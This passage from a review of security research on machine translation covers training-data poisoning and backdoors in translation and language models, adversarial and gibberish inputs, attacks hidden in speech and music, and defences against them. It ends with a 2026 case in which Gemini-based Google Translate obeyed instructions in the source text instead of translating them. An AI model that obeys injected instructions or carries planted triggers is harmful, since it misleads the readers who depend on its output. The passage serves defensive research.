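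The harmful pairs arise when the reverse model skips the adjective. The German then mentions Einstein without the insult in the English, so a model trained on the pair learns to add it. The reverse model skipped the added word in 2% to 19% of sentences, depending on the example. In a stronger version of the attack, which the researchers call smuggling, they kept only those sentences.

Their smaller experiment used about 200,000 genuine sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences for back-translation. It included 1,024 poisoned sentences.

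| Name or noun | Added word | Success, unselected sentences | Success, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | dopey | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| Van Gogh | madman | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| cigarette | wholesome | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth | flat | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Selection made little difference with this much poison, except for "earth" and "flat". Both words are common in the clean data, so the model had many correct examples to outweigh the false ones. When the attacker could add only 64 sentences, the attack without selection succeeded less than 10% of the time in every case.

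At larger scale, the attack depended on selecting the right sentences. The team trained a model on five million genuine pairs and five million English sentences. About 1,000 selected sentences, or 0.02% of the English text, were enough for a successful attack, while attacks using the same number of unselected sentences succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The poisoned model scored 33.5 BLEU, slightly above the clean model's 33.1.

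Keeping the reverse model secret offers little protection. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers chose their sentences using Google Translate instead of the reverse model that would later translate them.

One defence that has been tested is to repeat the genuine translations several times during training so that back-translated text has less influence. In a small experiment, this made the attack less successful but lowered BLEU by more than two points, from about 23. Part of that loss came from a mismatch in subject matter, since the genuine pairs were talk transcripts and the test sentences were news. In a larger experiment, attacks using selected sentences still succeeded 43% of the time when the genuine pairs were repeated eight times. Giving up back-translation would block this route of attack, but the model in the small experiment scored only 18.9 BLEU without it.

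Wang and colleagues also considered screening the English text with grammar checkers, sentiment analysers or language models. They doubted these would be precise enough, particularly if the defender doesn't know which name the attacker has chosen. Also, an English sentence that insults Einstein is legitimate training data if its German counterpart contains the same insult, so screening the pair after back-translation makes more sense than screening the English alone.

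### Poison that spreads between languages

In a multilingual translation model, all languages share one set of parameters and usually one vocabulary. This helps languages with little data benefit from what the model learns about others, but it can also spread false translations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained models to translate among English, Javanese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. They poisoned only the data labelled as Malay–Javanese, then tested translation from Indonesian into English.

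The team used three kinds of poisoned data, which can look different to a defender, and ran two common filters on the data. One identified the language of each sentence, and the other, LASER, measured how similar the two sides of each pair were in meaning. Each filter discarded the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores.

| Kind of poison | Success, Malay–Javanese | Success, Indonesian–English | Poison kept by language filter | Poison kept by LASER |
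|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words inserted on both sides | 17.7% | 13.8% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| One correct translation replaced | 39.8% | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Indonesian–English pairs with the wrong language labels | 27.4% | 19.9% | 50.7% | Nearly 100% |

A filter that deleted sentence pairs at random would have kept about 80% of the poisoned pairs. LASER kept more than that in every case, so it removed clean pairs at a higher rate than poisoned ones. Inserting random words raised the similarity score for language pairs with little data, but not for those with plenty. A check that works for German and English may therefore fail for the languages where a developer most needs automatic help.

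The success rates of 13–20% are much lower than those of the attacks on a single language pair, but the poison made up less than 0.01% of the training data. The attack probably works because related languages share many words and word fragments. If the model is trained on enough poisoned examples, it may associate a word with the false translation regardless of the language label.

The experiments with Tamil support this explanation. Tamil has its own script, so a Tamil trigger rarely resembles anything in the other languages. Attacks that poisoned Tamil–Javanese data succeeded about 90% of the time for that pair, about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, and never from English into Indonesian.

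A developer who inspects only the most heavily used language pairs can therefore miss poison elsewhere that affects them. Checking everything by hand isn't realistic for a system with hundreds of languages. The Tamil result suggests first checking the smaller languages that share a script and vocabulary with an important one. Words that don't belong to the labelled language also deserve attention. Triggers that exist in Indonesian but not in Malay were especially effective against Indonesian, probably because the Malay data contained no correct examples to counter them.

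Developers should also track quality separately for each language pair. The wrongly labelled sentences lowered Malay–Javanese BLEU from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average over all languages stayed at 20.6. The other two kinds of poison caused no comparable drop anywhere.

These experiments only simulate a shortage of training data, because Malay–Javanese has more data than many real low-resource pairs. The models also covered only six languages, so the results don't show how far poison would spread in a system covering hundreds. The study proposes no new defence.

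### Finding planted words with DOA

*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced Detect Outlier Alignment (DOA), a filter specifically for detecting poisoned examples. It relies on two signs of tampering: the translation contains something that the source does not, and the sentence reads better without it.

Suppose an attacker has added "suspected" before "refugee" in many English sentences, while the German sentences mention only a refugee. DOA proceeds as follows.

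1. Run a word-alignment program over all the training data. It estimates which source and target words correspond by looking at how often they occur together.
2. Extract short phrase pairs from the alignments. Since "suspected" has no German counterpart, it can end up in a phrase pair that links the German word for "refugee" to "suspected refugee".
3. Ignore phrase pairs that occur ten times or fewer.
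4. For each remaining phrase pair, take a sample of N sentences that contain it.
5. Edit the English side of each sentence. DOA tries deleting each word of the phrase, deleting the whole phrase, and replacing it with the most common alternative translation.
6. Use a language model, in this case GPT-2, to score each sentence before and after the edit.
7. If an edit improves enough of the sentences, discard every training pair that contains the phrase pair.

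The last step depends on two thresholds. DOA removes the phrase pair if

(number of sampled sentences that improve by at least ε) / N ≥ τ

For deletions, the researchers set ε to 1 and τ to 0.9, so at least 90% of the sentences had to improve. For replacements, they required a larger improvement (ε = 4) in at least 80% of the sentences. An adjective that makes sense in most contexts should pass this test, whereas one that an attacker has inserted mechanically should often sound out of place.

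Wang and colleagues tested DOA on small German–English and Czech–English datasets. Most of the attacks used eight ordinary triggers, including names, companies and words such as "vaccine", and the rest used five nonsense triggers. The table gives average attack success rates without and with the filter.

| Kind of poison | German to English | Czech to English |
|---|---|---|
| Word added to the translation | 89.1% → 20.0% | 89.3% → 23.3% |
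| Phrase added to the translation | 83.0% → 41.3% | 78.3% → 76.3% |
| Nonsense trigger in the source, word added to the translation | 46.2% → 27.7% | 91.2% → 0% |
| Nonsense trigger in the source, phrase added to the translation | 89.0% → 0% | 55.8% → 36.8% |
| Word replaced with a false one | 57.9% → 40.5% | 47.0% → 37.0% |
| Back-translation, unselected, word added | 34.1% → 5.2% | 38.4% → 12.5% |
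| Back-translation, unselected, phrase added | 46.3% → 8.1% | 32.0% → 16.3% |
| Back-translation, selected, word added | 63.8% → 10.7% | 63.8% → 32.3% |

Translation quality barely changed, with BLEU moving by no more than 0.3 points. DOA wrongly discarded many clean pairs, and for some kinds of poison most of the pairs it deleted were clean. But in the replacement tests these mistakes amounted to only a few hundred pairs, too few to affect translation. False alarms matter more when a live service blocks translations, because each one inconveniences a user.

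The averages hide large differences between individual attacks. When the poison added a phrase to German–English translations, attack success averaged 41% after DOA was applied. DOA missed the poisoned examples about immigrants and vaccines, while success for the other triggers fell to around zero. The researchers attribute a few failures to alignment errors, which led DOA to test the removal of necessary words. Because the results vary this much, a defender can't infer from the average how far DOA has weakened a particular attack.

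### Poisons that DOA can miss

DOA was weakest overall against replacements, detecting only about 12% of these poisoned pairs in German–English and 8% in Czech–English. If an attacker changes "help" to "stop", the target sentence still has the right number of words, and each appears to have a counterpart in the source. Deleting "stop" would probably make the sentence worse, and nothing in the English alone would lead a language model to flag it. The low detection rates matter because a replacement can reverse a sentence's meaning without adding an insult or awkward wording.

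Poison that changes both the source and the translation also lacks the asymmetry. When an attacker puts a nonsense word in the source and an unwanted phrase in the translation, the alignment program can link the two as if they were a normal translation. DOA still caught many of these examples, most likely because the attackers in the experiment inserted the text at random places where it disrupted the sentence, so it might miss a phrase that fits more naturally.

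The same goes for back-translated sentences in which the reverse model has translated the planted word correctly, because both sides then agree. DOA did well against the unselected version of that attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of poison the attack needs, since removing only part of it makes the attack fail.

DOA can also miss very small batches of poisoned examples, because it ignores phrases that occur ten times or fewer to save computing time. The researchers say this threshold had little influence on their results, but their attacks used at least 64 poisoned pairs. In the refugee experiment by Xu and colleagues, 16 pairs were enough for a success rate above 60% on a dataset of similar size.

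DOA also needs a good language model for the target language, and such models are rare for many of the languages in which LASER performed worst. The researchers tested DOA only on translation into English, so its value for Malay–Javanese data, for example, is unknown.

None of these studies tested an adaptive attacker against a defence designed to stop poisoning. Xu and colleagues came closest by making their poison resemble good translations, but they tested it against a general quality filter. The attacks on DOA came from earlier papers or from work on text classification, and nobody adapted them to evade DOA. Wang and colleagues did consider an attacker who also corrupts the language model that DOA uses, but judged this extremely unlikely. An attacker has easier options, such as replacing a word instead of adding one. The reported success rates after filtering are therefore best read as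 results for attackers who don't know about DOA.

### Poisoned language models

All these filters were tested on encoder-decoder translation models. Language-model translators learn from much larger collections of web text. Most of that text isn't arranged in sentence pairs, so a filter that compares a source with its translation can't check it.

A small number of poisoned documents can corrupt a model even when the training set is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean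 text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

In another experiment, closer to translation, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. The absolute number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

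This seems to conflict with the experiment by Xu and colleagues on the competition-winning system, where 512 poisoned pairs had almost no effect. The choice of trigger may explain the difference. That system had been trained on thousands of correct translations of "immigrant", which the poison had to outweigh, whereas a rare trigger has few or no clean examples to counter the poison. In both cases, the percentage of poison in the whole dataset is a poor measure of risk. A more useful measure for a particular name or phrase is how many correct examples the training data contains and how many false ones an attacker could add.

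Whether poison spreads between languages in language models seems to depend on the model. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to rate the toxicity of text in six languages, and poisoned 3.3% of the data in one language at a time. The poison taught the models to rate neutral sentences as toxic if they contained a trigger. In the five languages without poison, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time on average for Gemma, 11% for Llama 3.1 and 1% for Aya. The study's published averages also include the poisoned language.

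That experiment concerned toxicity classification, but it matters for translation because defenders use multilingual toxicity detectors. A detector poisoned through one language may give false alarms in others. The researchers also used an interpretability tool to try to trace the trigger's influence inside the models, but the tool did not reveal it.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed evidence on whether poison spreads between languages. In its own experiments, poison in English or Chinese mostly failed to affect the other language, even at 10% of the fine-tuning examples. The survey also describes an attack on GPT-4o in which poisoning one or two languages affected more than ten others, generally with success rates above 90%. A developer therefore can't assume that poison will stay in one language just because it did in a test on a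 different model.

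## Handling altered and nonsensical input

A model trained on clean data can still mistranslate a sentence written to cause errors. An attacker may try changing a word, swapping a few letters or submitting complete nonsense, and then keep the inputs that produce the wrong output. Both main model designs are vulnerable to these attacks.

### How an attacker finds the right change

Suppose an attacker wants a particular false translation of a sentence x. They look for an altered version, x′, that makes the false translation as probable as possible, which means minimising

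loss = −log p(false translation | x′)

They usually also limit how far x′ may depart from x, so that readers of the original notice nothing.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes are likely to help. A standard calculation gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the numbers that represent a token. If the current token has the list of numbers e and a possible replacement has the list e′, then

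change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · gradient

The attacker can estimate this for the whole vocabulary at once, test the most promising replacements on the model, keep the best one, and repeat until the false translation appears.

People who attack a commercial service usually see only its translations. They can submit many variations and use the results to guide the next attempt, or train a substitute model on the service's output and run the gradient search on that. The substitute may require very few queries to the service. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, assumed an attacker with only 50 sample texts. In text classification, their attack succeeded up to 51% of the time with a single query per text, and a version adapted to translation did more damage than earlier attacks.

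### Copying a commercial system

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) gave the best-known demonstration of the substitute approach in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a model on each system's German translations. They estimated that the data could cost an attacker as little as $10. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of the system it imitated.

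The team then ran two gradient attacks on the copies, using 200 news sentences. The first was meant to change one word of the translation to its opposite. The second replaced as much of the source as possible with nonsense while keeping the translation the same. This method can also produce gibberish that translates into abuse.

| System | Flipped word: success on the copy | Share of these that worked on the real system | Nonsense: success on the copy | Share of these that worked on the real system |
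|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack shows that roughly 10–19% of the sentences led to a successful attack on the real system. Those odds are good for an attacker, who needs only one attack to work. Attacks developed on a copy of Google's system worked on the original about twice as often as those developed on a model trained on public data, which worked 8.8% of the time.

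Some of the results could do harm. A small edit to a plea for help changed a dangerous temperature into a mild one in the translation. The team also found a phrase that made Bing omit everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences, which could hide a condition or a warning. These attacks worked in April 2020, and the team reported them to the companies.

Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence, which spoils the copy by returning slightly altered translations.

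1. Produce the normal translation and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard alternatives that differ too much from the normal translation, as measured by BLEU.
3. Estimate how training on each remaining alternative would change a copy, using ten saved versions of a translation model as stand-ins.
4. Return the alternative that would push the copy furthest off course, or the normal translation if no alternative is suitable.

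In a German-to-English simulation, one setting of the defence lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the defended system's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. Without the defence, 38% of the nonsense attacks carried over from the copy to the original. The defence reduced this to 32.5%, 29.5% or 27%, depending on how different the alternatives could be. In this experiment, 11.5% of attacks carried over even between models trained on separate data, so the defence removed about 20–40% of the extra risk that copying creates.

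That is a modest gain for a defence that gives every user slightly worse translations and requires 100 extra candidates for each sentence. The test also favoured the defender, since the stand-ins probably resembled the copy closely, as it had the same architecture and training sentences as the original. Spoiling copies does little against an attacker who searches by querying the service directly.

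### Two opposite verdicts from 2023

Two studies seem to disagree about how easily attackers can manipulate translation systems. *Translate your gibberish* (Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2023) reported that nonsense could make Google, DeepL and Yandex produce wrong or offensive translations. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) concluded that modern models are "only slightly vulnerable".

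Chertkov and colleagues looked for seven-letter Russian strings that aren't words but that come out as fluent English. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable and high when it finds it surprising:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | preceding tokens))

The search favoured high-perplexity strings with low-perplexity translations. It tried 1,000 of the roughly 43 billion possible strings on each service, concentrating on combinations that resembled earlier successes. All three services turned some of the gibberish into English words, such as "Knight", "Feelings" and "Today". Sequences of these strings sometimes became whole sentences.

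There is much less evidence of offensive output than the study's abstract suggests. The published lists of results contain only a few swear words, all from DeepL. These were accidental, since the search rewarded fluency and not offence. An attacker who rewarded offence might have found more on any of the three services. Some of the Google results came from an older version of the translator.

Burnyshev and colleagues altered real English sentences and translated them into Russian with two encoder-decoder models, Marian and mBART-50. They defined success in almost the opposite way.

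| | Chertkov and colleagues | Burnyshev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get fluent English from nonsense | Change the translation more than the source |
| Limits on the input | None on meaning, and odd strings scored better | Stay close to a real sentence |
| Access | Queries only | Full access for the gradient attacks |
| Measure | Perplexity of source and translation | Similarity before and after the attack |

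The gibberish would fail Burnyshev and colleagues' test at the outset because it doesn't resemble any real sentence. They argued that if a badly damaged source produces an equally damaged translation, the model has worked correctly. They therefore measured an attack's effect as the similarity between the original and altered sources minus the similarity between their translations. Simple character swaps had the largest effect, 0.25 on chrF, a measure of character overlap, while the gradient attack reached 0.13. On a measure of meaning, the effect was at most 0.06 for any of the three attacks they compared in detail.

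This measures average damage reasonably well, but it can miss the kind an attacker wants. In one example, the attack garbled the word "gallon", and the Russian translation described how many miles a car travels "to the hormone". Only one word changed on each side, so the measure registers little excess damage. The same would be true if the changed word were a price or a dose.

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sarizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) tested the same two model families with a more specific goal: to turn a positive film review into a negative translation, or the reverse, by replacing words in the review with similar ones. The attack needed only the system's translations and a separate sentiment classifier. Against Marian, it reversed the sentiment of 40% of English-to-French translations on one dataset. Three attacks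 that aimed only to reduce translation quality reversed the sentiment in 2–10% of cases.

Part of that difference comes from errors by the sentiment classifier. The researchers report that French speakers who judged 80 of the successful attacks agreed with the classifier about the sentiment of most, but not all, of the translations. Even so, the result shows that a model can look robust on average and still be vulnerable to an attacker with a specific aim. The success rate also depends on that aim, and fell to 23% for French and 18% for German when the goal was to change the apparent topic of a news story.

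### Hidden messages in speech and music

An attacker has more ways to alter speech than text, because a recording contains thousands of values per second and each can be changed slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make Meta's Seamless family of models and NVIDIA's Canary output one of five hostile remarks, whatever the speaker had said. They had full access to the models.

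At medium strength, the added sound made the largest Seamless model produce the chosen remark in English in 52 of 60 tests. A fainter version succeeded in 32. A sound optimised for English alone worked less often in other languages (14 to 30 of 60). Optimising it for English, Mandarin, German and French together raised success to 53 for Italian and 55 for Spanish, neither of which was included in the optimisation. One manipulated recording can therefore mislead audiences in several languages.

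At medium strength, listeners could probably hear some noise in the altered speech, although the researchers call the changes imperceptible. They measured a score of 1.4 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality that reaches about 4.5 for clean recordings. Most of the recordings remained easy to understand.

A second attack used music instead of speech. Liu and colleagues adjusted a music generator until the translation system recognised the chosen remark in the music. When they played the music through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone, the attack worked about half the time. It could threaten live events that use automatic interpretation, though it is harder to carry out in a conference hall than in a small room.

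The team tried five ways of processing the sound before translation. None requires any change to the model.

| Processing | Altered speech: attacks that still worked | Music: attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| Adding faint noise | 45 of 60 | 7 of 10 |
| Removing sound above 6 kHz | 35 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| MP3 compression | 27 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Resampling at 12 kHz | 21 of 60 | 4 of 10 |
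| Rounding each value to 8 bits | 12 of 60 | 4 of 10 |

Rounding was the most effective defence, but it mostly replaced the attacker's chosen insult with a different wrong translation, so listeners still did not learn what the speaker had said. The average similarity between the translation and the speaker's original meaning rose only from 0.03 to 0.14, where 1 means identical. Liu and colleagues warn that such processing may also make ordinary speech harder to translate.

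These attacks were not optimised to survive the processing. The researchers simulated a room's distortions while optimising the music so that it would survive playback there. An attacker who knew that a service rounds its audio could simulate the rounding in the same way, so 12 of 60 is probably too low for an adaptive attacker.

### Normalising characters

The simplest defence for text is to reverse changes that affect the computer but that readers can't see. The Latin and Cyrillic letters for "a" look the same but have different codes, so the system splits a word that mixes them into unfamiliar tokens. Invisible characters inside a word have the same effect. *Invisible Threats* (2023) cites earlier research in which invisible characters made Google Translate mistranslate text.

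Normalisation converts variant characters to a standard form before the text reaches the model. NFKC, a widely used Unicode procedure, merges variants of the same character but doesn't convert lookalikes from other scripts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that NFKC had no effect on a lookalike attack, and added a separate conversion table.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that removing invisible characters restored 97% of the attacked documents exactly. For lookalike characters, a short table of 47 pairs reversed 62% of the substitutions, compared with 98% for Unicode's full list. But the full list caused errors on clean text in four of the nine systems tested, while the short table caused none.

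Both 2026 studies were about detectors of AI-written text, but the result for invisible characters should carry over to translation, since a model that receives the restored text will translate it as it would the original. The lookalike tables need more care, because converting Cyrillic to Latin letters makes sense in an English document but would ruin a Russian one. A translation service can reduce this risk by converting lookalikes only in words that mix scripts, though it may still damage a username or brand name that mixes them on purpose. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, since Persian spelling requires one inside many words and some Indian scripts use them to control the shapes of letters.

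Careful normalisation leaves dialect and slang unchanged when they are written in ordinary characters. This makes it the safest of the text defences, but it addresses only disguised characters.

### Correcting spelling

A spelling corrector replaces words it doesn't recognise with likely alternatives. It could help against the character swaps that worked best for Burnyshev and colleagues, although they did not test this defence. It would do nothing against Sarizadeh and colleagues' attack, which used correctly spelled words.

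Correction may also be less necessary than it once was. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) found that large translation models and language models handle artificial spelling errors better than conventional translation models do. It is harder to establish whether this also holds for real informal writing. According to the study, a proper test would need messy sentences, cleaned versions of them and reference translations, and its researchers knew of no such collection.

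Apparent errors in informal writing are often deliberate. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) notes that a well-known set of Reddit posts doesn't have an especially high rate of misspellings. The posts differ from standard text more in their new words and names, borrowings from other languages, unusual grammar and emoticons. A corrector can do harm with all of these, for example by changing the surname "Fisch" to "Fish" or replacing a dialect word with a standard one that has a different meaning. Even an accurate translation of the corrected text would then misrepresent what the author wrote.

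A cautious service would correct a word only when one alternative is far more likely than the others, and would leave capitalised words alone. It could also show the user the corrected source, but this doesn't help a reader who can't understand the source language.

### Rejecting improbable text

Nonsensical input usually has high perplexity, so a service could measure the perplexity of each input and refuse to translate anything above a threshold. This should work well against Chertkov and colleagues' strings, since their search favoured high perplexity. It should also catch much of the gibberish that Wallace and colleagues produced. Two studies from 2026, however, show how hostile text can avoid high perplexity.

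In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used a two-phase gradient search that first changed English texts to make them harder to translate, often leaving them nonsensical, and then replaced more words to lower their perplexity. The final texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, compared with 69.3 for the originals, so a perplexity threshold would have been little help in telling them apart. Yet average translation quality across five languages and three models fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET. The drop was 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial language model, and 0.13 for an NLLB encoder-decoder model.

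Human raters distinguished the altered texts from the originals better than the perplexity score did. On a five-point scale, they rated the altered texts 2.4 for grammar, compared with 4.0 for the originals. The same language model guided the second phase and measured the result, so this tests an attacker who knows which model the filter uses. A filter based on a different model might do better. The search also often changed the subject of a text completely, so it shows that a low-perplexity text can be hard to translate, but not that an attacker can also keep the intended message.

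Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, put more effort into keeping the text readable. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) had already used reinforcement learning for this purpose in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, to find small edits that preserved a sentence's meaning. Zogaj and colleagues instead used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, to train a language model to rewrite whole texts.

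1. The language model writes several versions of the same English text.
2. Two translation models translate each version into Italian, and an automatic scorer estimates the quality.
3. Each version earns a reward for being hard to translate, with further rewards for good grammar, similar meaning and similar length.
4. Training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely in future.

The table compares the original texts with the language model's rewrites before and after this training. COMET scores are for Italian. The human ratings, from 1 to 100, come from ten native German speakers who read German translations.

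| | Original text | Rewrite before training | Rewrite after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (COMET) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Grammar errors per text | 3.45 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Translation quality (human) | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |
| Grammar of the English (human) | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| Naturalness of the English (human) | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |

The trained model's rewrites had less than half as many grammar errors as the originals, yet their translations were much worse. A filter that rejected texts with many errors would therefore have stopped more originals than rewrites. Human readers found the rewrites somewhat less natural, but the less natural ones did not reliably have the worst translations. Rewriting also worsened the translations of texts not used in training, lowering their COMET score from 0.74 to 0.54.

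The results from Zogaj and colleagues are strong evidence against relying on hostile input to look odd. They measured translation quality and not toxicity, so the results don't show that the method can produce abuse or a chosen falsehood. Fewer outputs would work for an attacker who needs a particular false sentence than for one who only wants a bad translation. A rewrite could also change the meaning of the original, since the reward required only moderate similarity to it.

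The rewrites are hard to distinguish from ordinary informal writing. The trained model tended to use colloquial phrases such as "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", and a filter strict enough to catch the rewrites would also reject a lot of slang. Dialect, unfamiliar names and languages with little data also tend to have high perplexity, because a language model has seen few examples of them. Even the 200 unaltered texts in Kalikman and colleagues' study varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for their average perplexity ran from about 27 to 112. As with toxicity flags, most rejections would probably be mistakes, because hostile input is rare. Showing a warning with the translation would do less harm than refusing to translate.

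### Paraphrasing

A service that can't recognise hostile text could paraphrase every input before translating it. Gradient attacks depend on exact tokens, so paraphrasing should often break them. A paraphraser might also replace the difficult idioms in text like Zogaj and colleagues' rewrites with plainer language. Both 2026 studies paraphrased ordinary text for comparison, but neither tested whether paraphrasing stops an attack.

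Their comparisons give some idea of how rewriting a text affects the quality of its translation. In Kalikman and colleagues' study, paraphrasing lowered the xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.88, but human ratings of the translations stayed about the same (3.8 before and 3.9 after). Zogaj and colleagues' untrained model also rewrote texts without reducing translation quality (see the middle column of the table).

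These scores miss the main danger, that the paraphrase changes what the author said, because they compare each translation with the paraphrase rather than the original. One original in Zogaj and colleagues' study mocked a celebrity for selling poshness to ordinary people. The untrained model's version added that the public was increasingly sceptical of her. A perfect translation of that version would still attribute an invented claim to the author. The model's rewrites were on average a third longer than the originals, but its prompt had asked for text that was harder to translate, so a paraphraser told to write simply might add less.

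Paraphrasing also affects more of the text than any other defence here. It tends to replace dialect and slang with standard language, and it may soften an insult or a threat, which creates deleted toxicity. If the paraphraser is a language model, it can also follow instructions hidden in the input. A less risky option is to translate both the original and the paraphrase, show the translation of the original, and flag the text when the two translations disagree on a name, a number or a negation. This roughly doubles the amount of translation needed, and legitimate wordplay would cause some false alarms.

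### Adversarial training

Developers can train the model to cope with altered input instead of repairing it. In adversarial training, they alter a source sentence, pair it with the correct translation of the original, and add the pair to the training data. The model then learns to give the same translation despite the change.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends this to the decoder. During training, a decoder normally receives the correct translation up to the word it has to predict. The method replaces some of those words too, mainly those affected by the changes to the source, so that the model learns to recover from an early mistake.

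*PAEG* (2022) alters whole phrases and periodically generates new examples as the model improves. It reports better translation quality and greater robustness to noisy input than earlier methods. It also warns that poor substitutions can harm the model. If an alteration turns "cheap" into "free" but the translation still means "cheap", the pair becomes the kind of mismatch that data filters try to remove.

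A variant that needs less computation adds random typos or imitates the features of social media text, without searching for the changes that do most damage. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) found that this recovered part of the quality lost on informal text. But *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on random character errors made almost no difference to the translation of Reddit posts. The paper treats that result as preliminary, but it fits the paper's observation that misspelling isn't the main difficulty in such text.

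With adversarial training, the model receives people's words exactly as they wrote them, which is a clear advantage for those who write in dialect or have unusual names. But the training improves the translation of those words only if its examples include similar language. Random typos in standard English won't help a model learn what a regional expression means.

Only developers who can train the model can use the method, and an attacker can repeat the search on the retrained version to find changes that still work. Rewrites like those of Zogaj and colleagues could provide harder training examples, but each would need a correct translation. Since current systems translate these texts badly, people would have to write or check many of the translations.

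## Training a language model to translate instructions instead of obeying them

A language-model translator can also fail by obeying a plain, correctly spelled command in the source text instead of translating it. Adversarial training on altered text doesn't help, because the command contains nothing unusual. Developers can try to prevent this failure by specialising the model so narrowly in translation that it no longer tends to follow instructions, or by showing it examples of commands that it should translate.

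### Google Translate in February 2026

On 12 December 2025, Google began using its Gemini language models in Google Translate. The first release was for users in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). Within two months, users found that they could make the service answer questions. When they typed a question in a language such as Chinese and added an English instruction on the next line, the service translated the question but printed an answer where the translated instruction should have been.

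*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a series of tests on 7 February. All the examples already in circulation worked except one, which produced a refusal. One of the questions got an answer only about half the time. The attack worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. The service translated normally if the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or on the same line as the question. Rewording the instruction also stopped the attack, but a commenter found another instruction that made the service expand a sentence into a paragraph, so blocking one known phrase would have been a poor fix.

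Some commenters got answers on a desktop computer but not on a phone, and others got none. A likely reason is that the new Advanced mode, which uses Gemini, answered questions and Classic mode did not, as Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) and Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* report. Haines, in *Google Translate PWNED*, tried a similar attack without access to Advanced mode and got an ordinary translation. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that one user also obtained dangerous content with this technique.

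Google had not commented when Android Authority covered the case on 9 February, and there appears to have been no later statement or confirmed fix. Some commenters could no longer get answers by 10 February, which could mean either that Google had fixed the problem or that it was serving them a different system. Google's bug bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection but covers attacks that leak private data or alter a victim's account. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google considers a bounty the wrong way to handle content problems and asks people to report them through the products themselves.

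The case shows that a widely used translation service obeyed instructions in its source text. Whether specialised training failed is unknown, because the exact model isn't publicly known and it's unclear how far Google had specialised it for translation. The service named its own model in some answers, but these are weak evidence, since other answers described it as a teacher.

The people in these tests also typed the instructions themselves, so they deceived nobody. The LessWrong tester did not try translating documents or websites, where a third party could plant an instruction for other readers. The version that worked would leave a line of English in the original, which an English-speaking reader might notice, but many people read only the translation.

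### Model size and worked examples

Researchers had measured this weakness in older models. Sun and Miceli-Barone asked models to translate questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give truthful answers. When they put a request for an answer before each question, a correct output would translate both the request and the question.

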